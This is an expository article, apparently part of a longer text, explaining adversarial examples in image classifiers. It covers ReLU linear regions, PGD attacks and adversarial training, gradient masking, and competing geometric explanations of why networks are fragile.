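# Input-space geometry as an explanation of adversarial examples

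## Adversarial examples and the regions of a ReLU network

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered very slightly to make a machine-learning model give a wrong answer. The model is usually an image classifier, a neural network that takes in pixel values and outputs a class such as "dog" or "truck". The altered picture looks the same or nearly the same to a person, and its correct class is unchanged, but the network's answer is different. Researchers have known of the effect in deep networks since 2013 and can produce it in practically any classifier trained in the ordinary way, but they still disagree about why it is possible. Some explanations are geometric and concern how a network divides up the space of all possible inputs, while others concern what the network has learned from its training data.

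### From the smallest perturbation to a fixed limit

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, discovered adversarial examples in deep networks and named them. For an image x and a given wrong class, they looked for the shortest perturbation r such that the network puts x + r in that class and every pixel stays in its legal range. Because the exact answer is hard to compute, they instead minimised a weighted sum of the length of r and the network's loss for the wrong class, and searched for a weight at which the network's prediction changed to that class. The loss is the quantity that training reduces, and it is high when the network gives a class a low probability. They found an adversarial example for every sample they tried.

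One of their networks for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, had a test error of 1.54%. Perturbations averaging 0.065 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, brought its accuracy to zero. Random noise of size 0.1 caused no errors on the same network, and noise of size 0.3 caused errors on 4.3% of images. The network was therefore fragile only in particular directions, which random noise almost never hits. Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues (2020), in *Optimism in the Face of Adversity*, describe this geometrically. A classifier divides the space of inputs into zones with different labels, and the decision boundary is the surface where the zones meet. For almost any input, that surface is far away in most directions and very near in a few. The input's boundary distance is the length of the smallest perturbation that reaches the surface.

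The length of a perturbation can be measured in several ways. Its L2 length is the square root of the sum of its squared changes, and its L-infinity length is the largest change to any single value. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of 32-by-32 colour photographs in ten classes, the usual limits are 8/255 in L-infinity and 0.5 in L2, with pixel values running from 0 to 1. The L-infinity limit lets an attacker change each of the image's 3,072 colour values by about 3% of its range. Changing every value by the full 8/255 moves the image an L2 distance of 8/255 × √3072, or about 1.74, which is more than three times the L2 limit.

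In most later work, researchers fix such a limit, ε, and ask whether any perturbation within it succeeds. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, define an adversarial example for a correctly classified x as a point z that lies within ε of x and that the network assigns to a different class. This definition doesn't refer to the true class of z, so researchers rely on ε being small enough that z has the same true class as x.

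Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a network still classifies correctly under the strongest attack tried within the limit ε. Ideally, this would equal the share of inputs that the network classifies correctly and whose boundary distance exceeds ε. But an attack can miss adversarial examples that exist, so robust accuracy measured with an attack is an upper bound on that share.

### Attacks, adversarial training and false robustness

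An attacker who has the network's weights can compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, that is, how fast the loss rises as each pixel value increases. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, used it for a fast attack that takes one step, moving every pixel by ε in whichever direction raises the loss. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write the L-infinity version as

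x^(t+1) = Π( x^t + α · sign( ∇ₓ L(θ, x^t, y) ) )

where L is the loss, θ the network's weights, y the true class and α the step size. The sign function keeps only the direction of each gradient entry, and Π pulls any value that has left the allowed range back to its nearest edge. The attack usually starts from a random point within the limit. Despite the word "descent", it climbs the loss.

Adversarial training puts this attack inside the training loop. Mądry and colleagues state the goal as

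min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over allowed δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

For each batch of images, the procedure runs PGD against the current network to approximate the inner maximum, then updates the weights on the attacked images to reduce the outer loss. On CIFAR-10, with seven PGD steps of size 2 and a limit of 8 on the 0–255 scale, this gave a network with 87.3% accuracy on clean images and 45.8% against a 20-step PGD attack. The same architecture reached 95.2% on clean images after ordinary training. Networks trained on one-step attacks at this limit overfitted to those attacks and had no resistance to PGD. Small networks trained against PGD assigned every image to the same class.

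PGD needs informative gradients, but a network can lack them without being robust, a problem called gradient masking. Croce and Hein describe a simple way this can happen. The gradient of the standard loss, cross-entropy, shrinks towards zero as the network's probability for the true class approaches 1. Multiplying all of a network's class scores by a large constant doesn't change its decisions, but it pushes the probabilities to 0 or 1, and computer arithmetic then rounds the gradient to zero, so PGD has no direction to follow. One CIFAR-10 network in their tests had 81.3% clean accuracy and appeared to keep 79.67% under an attack on the cross-entropy loss, but other attacks reduced its accuracy to about 40%.

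*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from a single leading conference and found that seven relied on masked gradients. Its attacks broke six of those seven completely and one partly. Adversarial training, one of the two defences that did not rely on masked gradients, kept 47% accuracy under attack. The paper also listed warning signs of masked gradients: one-step attacks that beat iterative ones, attacks without gradients that beat attacks with them, random search that finds adversarial examples where PGD finds none, and an attack that fails even when the perturbation has no limit.

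AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein built in response, is now the standard test. It combines four attacks with fixed settings. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, one of them using a loss that doesn't change when the network's scores are rescaled. The third, FAB, searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the class, and the fourth, Square Attack, uses random search and no gradients. An input counts against the model if any of the four succeeds. AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper reported for all but one of 49 published models without random components, and for 13 the drop was more than ten percentage points. One defence's robust accuracy fell from 31.4% to zero, while that of the adversarially trained network from Mądry's group fell only three points, to 44.04%.

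Defences have improved since then, but only partly. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) collected 98 adversarially trained CIFAR-10 models with published AutoAttack results at 8/255. The best has 75.28% robust accuracy and 93.6% clean accuracy, and the mean robust accuracy is 53.44%. Their clean accuracy is on average about 7.6 points lower than that of ordinary networks with the same or a similar architecture. The history of broken defences also matters when weighing explanations of adversarial examples, because a training change that raises accuracy under PGD alone may only have made the gradients less useful to the attack.

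### Why a ReLU network is linear in pieces

The geometric explanations start from a fact about the most studied kind of network. Each unit in such a network takes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant, and passes the result z through the function ReLU(z) = max(0, z). If z is positive the unit is on and passes z along unchanged. Otherwise it is off and puts out zero. A network with one hidden layer computes

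f(x) = W₂ ReLU(W₁x + b₁) + b₂

where W₁ and W₂ are matrices of weights and b₁ and b₂ are vectors of constants. For a given input, let D be the diagonal matrix that has a 1 for each unit that is on and a 0 for each unit that is off. Multiplying by D does exactly what the ReLU does at that input, so

f(x) = W₂D(W₁x + b₁) + b₂ = Ax + b, with A = W₂DW₁ and b = W₂Db₁ + b₂

D depends only on the on/off pattern. As long as the pattern stays the same, A and b stay the same, and the network is a single linear function plus a constant. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (Black, Sharkey and colleagues, 2022) gives an equivalent description, in which switching a unit off sets its row of the weight matrix to zero. For a network with L layers of weights, the product becomes A = W_L D_(L−1) W_(L−1) … D₁W₁.

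The set of inputs that share a pattern is a linear region. Within a region, the input to every unit, however deep, is a linear function of x, so the condition "this unit is on" is a linear inequality. *Exact and Consistent Interpretation for Piecewise Linear Neural Networks* (2018) uses this to prove that each region is a convex polytope, a possibly unbounded solid with flat faces and no dents.

The faces are the region boundaries, and each consists of points where one unit's input is exactly zero. For a unit in the first layer, the surface where this happens is a hyperplane. For a later unit, the surface bends wherever it crosses the boundary of an earlier one. Patel and Montúfar (2025), in *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks*, define the boundary set as the points where the slope of the network jumps. They caution that two neighbouring patterns could produce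 the same slope, so the pattern would change where the slope does not. This occurs only for exceptional choices of weights.

An image network has far too many regions to list, so researchers work locally. In *Deep Networks Always Grok and Here is Why*, Humayun, Balestriero and Baraniuk (2024) compute exact maps of the regions on two-dimensional slices of the input space and count how many units switch within a small neighbourhood of a data point. This count estimates local complexity, the density of region boundaries around the data.

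### Two kinds of boundary

It is easy to confuse region boundaries with the decision boundary, and a network with two units is enough to separate them. Take

f(x1, x2) = ReLU(x1) + ReLU(x2) − 1

and let the predicted class be the sign of f. The plane falls into four linear regions, which are the four quadrants.

| Region | Units on | A | b |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 > 0, x2 > 0 | both | (1, 1) | −1 |
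| x1 > 0, x2 ≤ 0 | first | (1, 0) | −1 |
| x1 ≤ 0, x2 > 0 | second | (0, 1) | −1 |
| x1 ≤ 0, x2 ≤ 0 | neither | (0, 0) | −1 |

The region boundaries are the two axes. The predicted class is the same on both sides of an axis at almost every point along it. The decision boundary, where f = 0, consists of the segment from (0, 1) to (1, 0), a half-line running left from (0, 1), and another running down from (1, 0). It is straight inside each region and bends where it crosses the axes.

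The point (0.1, 0.2) is 0.1 from the nearest region boundary, the axis x1 = 0. Here f = −0.7 and the slope has length √2, so the L2 distance to the decision boundary is 0.7/√2, about 0.49. The point (0.45, 0.5) is 0.45 from the nearest region boundary but only 0.05/√2, about 0.035, from the decision boundary. A small perturbation can therefore flip the class of the second point but not the first, even though the first is much closer to a region boundary.

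The shortest attack on (0.1, 0.2) runs diagonally to (0.45, 0.55) without leaving its region, so the axis near the starting point does not affect it. The distance from a data point to the nearest region boundary therefore does not by itself determine how vulnerable the point is. An explanation of adversarial examples based on region boundaries must also show why the density of these boundaries should correlate with the distance to the decision boundary in trained networks.

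The same network also contains a small example of gradient masking. At (−0.1, −0.1) both units are off and A is zero, so PGD started there does not move, whatever its limit, even though the decision boundary is about 0.85 away. Random starts often land outside the flat region, which is one reason to use them.

### Smooth activations

Many current networks do not use ReLU. According to *Universal Smoothness via Bernstein Polynomials* (2026), the most common activation functions in large vision and language models are GELU and variants of a similar function called Swish. GELU(z) is z multiplied by the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. Its slope changes gradually, so a GELU network has no exact linear regions or region boundaries.

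The division of input space into linear regions still holds approximately for GELU and Swish, because both behave more like ReLU the further z is from zero (*The Principles of Deep Learning Theory*, 2021). GELU's slope is 0.5 at z = 0, about 1.01 at z = 3 and about −0.01 at z = −3, compared with 1 and 0 for ReLU at z = 3 and z = −3. The sharp boundary where a ReLU unit switches becomes a band, and the unit is effectively on or off for inputs well outside it. *From Hard to Soft* (Balestriero and Baraniuk, 2018) makes the relation precise by treating ReLU as a hard choice of the region an input belongs to and replacing that choice with a probability. This gives a smooth unit of the Swish type, with a parameter that sets how close it is to ReLU. Humayun and colleagues counted a GELU unit as switching when its input changes sign, and found that local complexity developed during training much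 as it did in ReLU networks.

The piecewise-linear description needs a larger change for some designs, such as gated linear units, which multiply two weighted sums together. *Divine Benevolence is an $x^2$* (2026) shows that this makes the pieces quadratic instead of linear. The cells remain, but no single matrix A describes the network inside a cell.

Adversarial examples do not require region boundaries. Szegedy and colleagues also attacked a linear classifier on MNIST, which has no hidden units and therefore a single linear region covering the whole input space. An average perturbation of 0.062 per pixel was enough to reduce its accuracy to zero. The network that needed 0.065 used sigmoid units, which are smooth, so it had no region boundaries either. Region boundaries may still help determine how robust a deep ReLU network is.

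### Four explanations

When *Towards Robustness of Neural Networks* (2021) reviewed the leading hypotheses, there was no consensus on what causes adversarial examples. Four explanations remain worth comparing.

- Training leaves the decision boundary a short distance from nearly every input in at least a few directions, and small perturbations cross it there.
- Region boundaries crowd around the data, so the network's slope changes often within a small neighbourhood and its output becomes unstable.
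- The network relies on non-robust features, input patterns that predict the class on ordinary data but that a small perturbation can reverse.
- The network stores more features than a layer has dimensions (superposition), so the features overlap and an attacker can use one to activate another falsely.

Each of these explanations can account for a failure after it happens, but a harder test is whether it lets a researcher predict what will make a network robust.

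## Decision boundaries that lie close to the data

An attack limited to ε can succeed only if the decision boundary lies within ε of the image, so the explanation based on boundary distance is true almost by definition. This holds whatever features the network uses and however many linear regions surround the image, so any other explanation must also explain why the boundary is close. Saying that the boundary is close therefore only restates that the network is vulnerable, without explaining why training leaves the boundary there. Researchers have looked for the cause in the shape of the data, the course of training and the geometry of high-dimensional space.

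### From a linear classifier to DeepFool

For a linear classifier the distance has an exact formula. Let f(x) = w·x + b, and let the sign of f be the predicted class. A perturbation r reaches the boundary when f(x + r) = 0, which requires w·r = −f(x). The size of w·r is at most ‖w‖‖r‖, so r must be at least |f(x)|/‖w‖ long. A perturbation that points along w has exactly this length:

boundary distance = |f(x)| / ‖w‖, reached by r = −f(x) w / ‖w‖²

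The distance from an input to the boundary is the score divided by the slope, so a boundary can be close because the score is small or because the slope is steep. Multiplying f by a constant doesn't change the distance, since it scales the score and the slope equally. For L-infinity perturbations, the divisor is the sum of the absolute values of the weights instead of their L2 norm.

The formula also explains why random noise must be much larger than an adversarial perturbation to have the same effect. In n dimensions, a random direction typically overlaps with w by only about 1/√n, so a random perturbation must be about √n times as long as the most effective one, or 55 times as long for a CIFAR-10 image. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues point out that linear classifiers resist random noise, as deep networks do.

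*DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) extended the linear distance formula to neural networks. The method treats the network as linear, using its scores and gradients at the current point. It estimates the distance to the boundary with each rival class by dividing the gap between the two scores by the length of the difference between their gradients. It then steps to the nearest estimated boundary and repeats the process until the predicted class changes. Because the steps tend to end exactly on the boundary, the method lengthens the total perturbation by 2% to cross it.

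DeepFool's linear approximation is exact inside a linear region of a ReLU network, so errors arise only outside that region. The two-unit network from the previous section, f = ReLU(x1) + ReLU(x2) − 1, shows both cases. From (0.1, 0.2), DeepFool reaches the nearest boundary point, (0.45, 0.55), in one step. From (−0.1, 0.2), only the second unit is on and the gradient is (0, 1), so DeepFool moves straight up by 0.8 to (−0.1, 1). The nearest boundary point, (0.35, 0.65), is only 0.64 away, but it lies in the neighbouring region, where the gradient is different. DeepFool therefore gives an upper bound on the distance.

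The bound was small for every network that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tested on photographs. On CIFAR-10, the average perturbation was 2.3% of the image's length for one network and 3.0% for another. For GoogLeNet, a much larger network trained on ImageNet, it was 0.19%. The true distances are smaller still. *SuperDeepFool* (Abdollahpoorrostam, Abroshan and Moosavi-Dezfooli, 2023) reduced the median L2 perturbation for a CIFAR-10 network from 0.15 to 0.10 by adding a step that makes the perturbation more nearly perpendicular to the boundary.

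### Boundary tilting

A boundary can lie close to the data without reducing accuracy. Suppose that x2 = 0 for every input and that the true class is the sign of x1. The boundary x1 + t·x2 = 0 then classifies every input correctly for any value of t. But the distance from the point (1, 0) to the boundary is 1/√(1 + t²), which is 1 for t = 0 and about 0.1 for t = 10. The shortest perturbation that reaches the boundary at t = 10 is about (−0.01, −0.1), which lies almost entirely along x2, the direction in which the data do not vary.

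Tanay and Griffin generalised this to directions in which the data vary only slightly in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016). For normally distributed data, they derived the share of inputs that change class when the boundary tilts. If the variance along the tilting direction is a millionth of the variance across the boundary, a tilt from 9° to 81° changes the class of only 0.2% of inputs. But it reduces the distance from the boundary to a point with no component in the tilting direction by a factor of about 6.3.

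This shows that a boundary can tilt with little effect on accuracy, but it doesn't explain why a trained boundary would tilt. Tanay and Griffin attributed the tilting to overfitting. They trained support vector machines, linear classifiers that try to keep a wide gap between two classes, to tell the digit 3 from 7 in MNIST. They compared each trained boundary with the one halfway between the average 3 and the average 7. The angle between the two was about 4° under the strongest regularisation and about 83° under the weakest. Test error was lowest at an intermediate setting. With weaker regularisation than that, training error approached zero, test error rose, and the boundary tilted along directions of low variance. The perturbations that fooled these overfitted classifiers were small and looked like random noise, as they do for deep networks.

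Preprocessing could produce a far more extreme tilt. When Tanay and Griffin first rescaled the data to have equal variance in every direction, tiny numerical errors in directions where the data had barely varied dominated the classifier. Its test error was only 1.5%, but perturbations of around 10⁻¹⁸ changed its answers. Test accuracy is therefore a very poor guide to boundary distance, even for a linear model.

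The extension of tilting to deep networks was a hypothesis, based mainly on how similar the perturbations looked. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* later added a related conjecture that adversarial training removes tilting along low-variance directions. The MNIST experiment limits how much tilting can explain, because the boundary never tilted along directions in which the data had no variance. In the example with x2 = 0, the gradient for the weight on x2 is zero at every training point, so any tilt must be left over from the initial weights. Tilting by overfitting needs directions with some variance, and these might also carry some information about the class.

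The second is that adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks are less accurate on clean images than ordinary ones. If the tilt were purely overfitting, removing it would not reduce accuracy and might increase it, as it did for the digits. Adversarial training may just be an inefficient way to straighten the boundary, but we would also expect the loss if the directions that robust networks no longer use help to predict the class.

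### Dimples around the data

Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021), in *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, proposed that training brings the decision boundary close to the data in two phases. They start from the common view that natural images lie on or near a data manifold, a surface with far fewer dimensions than pixel space. In their model, a fast "clinging" phase pulls the initially random boundary towards the whole manifold. In a slower "dimpling" phase, the boundary bends slightly to one side of the manifold around images of one class and slightly to the other side around images of the other class.

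Gentle bends in the decision boundary are easier to learn than sharp ones, and the dimples can stay shallow if the network's score changes steeply at right angles to the manifold. Because of this steep slope, a small perturbation is enough to cross the boundary. The perturbation doesn't resemble the target class because it points away from all natural images. On this account, adversarial training makes the dimples deeper, which requires sharper bends and so reduces accuracy somewhat.

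Both phases are visible when a small network learns to classify points on a line in a plane, or on a plane in three-dimensional space. For a large CIFAR-10 network, Shamir and colleagues could only measure the average distance from test images to the boundary during training. This distance dropped in the first few epochs and then fluctuated. But it was already small before training began, so clinging can account for only part of how close the boundary is to the images.

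They also compared attacks along the manifold with attacks away from it. To approximate the manifold, they trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into k numbers and rebuilds it. They then took the k directions in which the rebuilt image moves when those numbers change. An attack confined to these directions needed perturbations several times as long as those of an unrestricted attack. On CIFAR-10, perturbations in these directions had an average length of 1.87, compared with 0.305 for an attack confined to the remaining directions.

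This support is weaker than it looks when compared with what k random directions would give. By the distance formula, an attack confined to a subspace must travel |f(x)| divided by the length of the gradient's component in that subspace. If the gradient is unrelated to the subspace, that component is about √(k/n) of the gradient's full length, so the attack must go about √(n/k) times as far as an unrestricted one. Shamir and colleagues calculated the same benchmark for a different measurement, the length of an unrestricted perturbation divided by the length of its on-manifold part.

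| Dataset | k of n dimensions | On-manifold attack, relative length | Perturbation ÷ its on-manifold part | Either ratio for random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 16 of 784 | 3.6 | 3.7 | 7.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 128 of 3,072 | 6.2 | 5.6 | 4.9 |
| ImageNet | 3,584 of 150,528 | 5.7 | 5.5 | 6.5 |

Only the CIFAR-10 perturbations point away from the manifold more than random vectors would, and the difference is small. The MNIST perturbations lie along it considerably more than random vectors would. Most directions in pixel space are nearly perpendicular to any small set of directions, so these results can be explained without assuming that networks have become especially steep in directions away from the data.

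The autoencoder also approximates the manifold too coarsely to establish which points are on it at the scale of an attack. Shamir and colleagues report an average L2 distance of 7.88 between a CIFAR-10 image and its reconstruction, about 25 times the length of a typical perturbation. Their reported mean squared error of 0.0001 per value would imply a distance of only about 0.55, which is still larger than the perturbation.

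### Adversarial examples on the data manifold

Shamir and colleagues cite a 2019 study in which Stutz, Hein and Schiele found that ordinary adversarial examples leave the manifold but others exist on it. An explanation based on unused directions might therefore be enough only for the off-manifold examples. Stutz and colleagues regarded the on-manifold examples as generalisation errors, the same kind of mistake a network makes on unseen test images.

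These explanations are easier to test on an artificial task whose manifold is known exactly. In *Adversarial Spheres* (2018), Gilmer and colleagues trained networks to tell apart points on two concentric spheres. Even networks with a test error below one in ten million had adversarial examples close to most points, including when the search stayed on the sphere. Tilting into unused directions and dimpling at right angles to the data both require moving off the manifold, which on a sphere means moving towards or away from the centre, so neither can produce the examples found on the sphere. Both mechanisms could still contribute on natural images, where there are many unused directions, but neither can be the only cause of adversarial examples.

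### What high dimension makes inevitable

*Adversarial Spheres* attributes its result to high-dimensional geometry. On a sphere with many dimensions, nearly all points lie close to any region that covers a fixed share of the surface. So if a classifier makes errors on such a share, most correctly classified points lie near an error. Gilmer and colleagues proved that any model with a small constant error rate on the spheres is vulnerable to perturbations of size proportional to 1/√n, where n is the number of dimensions.

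This result links closeness to errors but does not show that the errors are unavoidable. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes a nearly perfect robust classifier for the same task. Two random points on a high-dimensional sphere of radius r are almost always about r√2 apart. The inner sphere has radius 1, so the classifier counts two points as neighbours if the distance between them is below a threshold slightly above √2. Nearly all points on the inner sphere are then neighbours of one another, while points on the larger outer sphere have no neighbours. Counting neighbours therefore separates the classes with a wide margin. Since the task permits robustness, the difficulty in *Adversarial Spheres* came from what standard networks learn.

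Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, proved a result that applies to any classifier, given certain assumptions about the data. Their argument for the sphere goes as follows.

1. Choose a class whose predicted region covers at most half of the sphere. The rest of the sphere then covers at least half.
2. Expand the rest by a distance ε in every direction. An isoperimetric inequality, which bounds how little a set can grow, guarantees that the result is at least as large as an expanded half-sphere.
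3. In n dimensions, an expanded half-sphere covers everything except a share of at most √(π/8)·exp(−(n−1)ε²/2). Only points in this leftover share are both correctly classified and safe from perturbations of length ε.
4. If the density of the class is nowhere more than V times the uniform density, the probability that one of its points is safe is at most V times the leftover share.

For images, whose pixel values fill a cube instead of a sphere, the corresponding L2 result is

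P(misclassified or within ε of another predicted class) ≥ 1 − U · exp(−2πε²) / (2πε)

where U is the highest density of the class, with 1 for a uniform distribution. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* gives a general summary of such results: any division of a sphere, ball or cube into a few pieces of reasonable size leaves most uniformly distributed points close to another piece.

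Whether the theorem matters in practice depends on its assumption about density. For a uniform class and the usual CIFAR-10 limit of ε = 0.5, the theorem guarantees that at least 93% of points are vulnerable or misclassified, but it guarantees nothing at that limit once U exceeds about 15. Natural images are far more concentrated than this. If each of the 3,072 values in a class stayed within half of its possible range, U would be at least 2³⁰⁷², or about 10⁹²⁵. The theorem would then guarantee nothing until ε reached about 18. For comparison, two images of pure random noise are only about 23 apart. For L-infinity perturbations of 8/255, this form of the bound guarantees nothing even for a uniform class.

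Shafahi and colleagues concluded that the distribution of the data matters more than the number of dimensions. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) lists similar conditions: either the class densities stay bounded as the dimension grows, or the classifier has an error region and the data distribution is concentrated, meaning that nearly all of the data lies close to any sizeable set.

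Tanay and Griffin tested the role of dimension by enlarging the MNIST digits from 28 × 28 to 200 × 200 pixels, which multiplied the number of dimensions by more than 50. The perturbation needed to fool the classifier on 99% of digits grew from 4.6 to 31, nearly in proportion to the side length of the images, and was no less visible to a person. Adding pixels that carried little new information therefore did not make the classifier more fragile. This counts against the argument by Goodfellow and colleagues that linear behaviour in many dimensions is sufficient for adversarial examples.

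The boundary's total size is a separate property from its closeness to the data. In *Understanding the Geometry of Deep Learning with Decision Boundary Volume*, Burfitt, Brodzki and Dłotko (2026) estimate the boundary's surface volume, the high-dimensional counterpart of area. They draw random points in a chosen part of input space and use a one-step attack to find how many lie within a small distance of the boundary. In convolutional networks trained with different amounts of dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, smaller boundaries were associated with better test accuracy. For fully connected networks, the relationship varied between datasets.

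These experiments concern ordinary accuracy, not robustness, and a small boundary can still lie close to the data. In the tilting example, the boundaries for t = 0 and t = 10 have the same length inside any circle around the origin, but one is ten times closer to the data. Boundary volume near the training data should therefore be more relevant to robustness than volume over the whole input space, and this is one of the three regions in which Burfitt and colleagues propose measuring it.

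### How much of input space a network assigns to a class

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, look for the cause in the perceptual manifold of a class, which they define as the set of all possible images that the network assigns to that class with more than 90% probability. People would accept only a tiny part of pixel space as pictures of cats. If a network's "cat" set extends through nearly all of pixel space, every picture of a dog or a truck will lie close to it.

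To measure this set, they start from an image of uniform random noise and repeatedly adjust it to raise the probability of the class, keeping pixel values in their legal range. They stop when the probability passes 90%. After collecting up to a million such images, they compute the covariance matrix and its eigenvalues λ₁, λ₂, …, which are the variances along the principal directions of the sample. The participation ratio is

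d = (Σ λⱼ)² / Σ λⱼ²

If k eigenvalues are equal and the others are zero, d is exactly k. If one eigenvalue dominates, d is close to 1.

For a standard CIFAR-10 network with 94.78% clean accuracy and no robust accuracy, the participation ratio was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072, compared with about 10 for natural images of one class. Across 18 networks, those with higher robust accuracy tended to have lower participation ratios, though even the most robust had values of about 250. The distance from a random starting image to the perceptual manifold also grew as the participation ratio fell, with squared distances ranging from near zero to about 600. Salvatore and colleagues present both relationships as plots, without correlation coefficients. They found the same trends on ImageNet, where a standard network had a participation ratio above 130,000 out of a possible 150,528.

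They conclude that robustness requires perceptual manifolds with far fewer dimensions. In the usual mathematical sense, though, these manifolds have all 3,072 dimensions for every network, robust or not. A network's probabilities change continuously with its input, so if it is more than 90% confident about one image, it is also more than 90% confident about every image in some small ball around it. The participation ratio instead measures how widely the sampled images spread, which depends on the sampling method.

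The starting noise alone could account for the figure of 3,060. A million images of pure uniform noise would have a participation ratio of about 3,063, slightly below 3,072 because the sample is finite. If a network becomes confident after a very small adjustment, the final image is almost the same as the initial noise, so the participation ratio barely changes. Other measurements by Salvatore and colleagues fit this reading. The standard network's samples had the flat frequency spectrum of white noise, and their eigenvalues formed a narrow peak around 0.1, close to the variance of 1/12 that uniform noise has in every direction.

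In their tests on CLIP, a model that matches images to text, a prompt of meaningless letters gave about as high a participation ratio at full resolution as "a photo of a bedroom". A measure of how a model represents a class should distinguish the two prompts, so this result also suggests that the participation ratio mostly reflects the starting noise.

The sampling method also creates part of the link between dimension and distance. Both are measured from the same runs, and when an image has to move further before the network is confident, the network's gradients can replace more of the initial noise with patterns that many samples share. The 90% threshold strengthens this effect because it is above the usual confidence of robust networks, which typically assign only 60–70% probability to the correct class on CIFAR-10 images they classify correctly. Standard networks often exceed 95% on natural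 images.

Robust accuracy is a more independent measurement because it comes from AutoAttack on natural images, so its correlation with the participation ratio is evidence that the two are related. But a network that resists small changes to photographs will probably also resist small changes to noise, which would lower its participation ratio even if dimension had no separate effect on robustness. None of the 18 networks was trained to reduce the participation ratio, so the comparison cannot show whether doing so would improve robustness.

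Salvatore and colleagues tested the effect of the starting point for one class, "truck", by starting from natural images of other classes instead of noise. The distances were slightly shorter but closely correlated with the distances from noise, which supports using noise to measure distance. They did not report the participation ratio of samples that began as natural images, so the effect of the starting point on dimension remains untested. A stronger control would compare networks after adjustments of equal length, or check whether the ranking by dimension stays the same when the starting images change.

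Their theoretical model also fails to explain adversarial examples, because it predicts distances much larger than those in actual attacks. It treats the perceptual manifold as a d-dimensional ellipsoid placed at random in pixel space. The expected squared distance from a random image to this ellipsoid falls from about 500 at low d to about 50 when d reaches 3,072, but that is still a distance of about 7, or 14 times the usual L2 limit.

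Some of the results are harder to attribute to the sampling alone. For the most robust network whose samples the paper shows, the classes with the lowest participation ratios yielded recognisable horses, dogs and deer, although every sample had started as noise. A long adjustment explains why the noise disappeared, but for an animal to appear in its place, the network's gradients must have contained information about the animal's shape. However, a lower participation ratio does not seem necessary for considerable robustness. Another network, with 43% robust accuracy, had participation ratios between 1,397 and 3,016, and its samples still looked like noise.

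## Region boundaries crowded around the data

The slope of a ReLU network changes at every region boundary. If many boundaries pass close to an image, the slope at the image is a poor guide to how the network behaves a short distance away. Earlier work had found that the total number of linear regions barely changes during ordinary training. Daroczy (2020) therefore hypothesised, in *Tangent Space Sensitivity and Distribution of Linear Regions in ReLU Networks*, that training changes how the regions are distributed, and that this might be related to adversarial robustness.

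Humayun and colleagues later argued that ordinary networks become robust if trained for long enough, even without adversarial training, because region boundaries move away from the data. They call this delayed robustness and treat it as a form of grokking, in which a network's test accuracy rises long after its training error has reached almost zero.

### Counting region boundaries near a point

To test this, they needed a measure of how many region boundaries lie near an image. Their estimate of local complexity works as follows.

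1. Take a data point x, a small radius r, and P random directions v₁, …, v_P at right angles to each other.
2. Mark the 2P points x + r·v_p and x − r·v_p. These are the corners of a cross-polytope, which in two dimensions is a square and in three dimensions an octahedron.
3. Feed all the corners into the first layer and count the units whose input is positive at some corners and negative at others. The surface where such a unit switches must pass through the cross-polytope.
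4. Feed the first layer's outputs for the corners into the second layer, count again, and continue through the network.

The count is exact for the first layer but approximate for deeper ones, because earlier layers bend the neighbourhood and the method follows only its corners. In a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, this distortion stayed low for radii up to 0.014 and grew almost exponentially with depth for larger ones. Most of the experiments used P = 25 and a radius of r = 0.005, and averaged over about a thousand points. For one MNIST network, Humayun and colleagues compared the estimate with exact region counts at 20 stages of training and found the same falls and rises in both.

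The method counts units, and there can be many more regions than units. *Region Seeding via Pre-Activation Regularization* (Wei, Qi and Shen, 2026) proves that a small convex neighbourhood crossed by the switching surfaces of I units contains at least I + 1 regions, provided the surfaces meet in a generic way. If each surface is also flat there, the maximum in d dimensions is the sum of the binomial coefficients "I choose k" for k from 0 to d. Ten such units produce between 11 and 56 regions in two dimensions, and up to 1,024 in ten or more dimensions.

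The neighbourhood is also tiny compared with an adversarial perturbation. Changing every value of a CIFAR-10 image by 0.03 moves it an L2 distance of 1.66, over 300 times the usual radius. The measure therefore describes the network immediately around an image but not along most of the path to an adversarial example.

### Three phases of training

Local complexity usually went through three phases. It fell at first, though this depended on how the network was initialised. It then rose around both training and test images, generally until the network had fitted its training set. Finally it fell again, while accuracy on attacked images increased.

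The main example is a ResNet-18, an 18-layer convolutional network, trained on CIFAR-10 without batch normalisation or weight decay. Its accuracy under PGD began to rise after about 10⁴ training steps and nearly matched its accuracy on clean images after about 2 × 10⁵ steps. A fully connected network with four layers of 200 units, trained on 1,000 MNIST digits, also began to resist attacks after about 10⁴ steps. Humayun and colleagues report delayed robustness for smaller convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and for a ResNet-18 on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. They also report it for a 12-layer language model trained on Shakespeare, where the attack perturbed the vectors representing the input characters.

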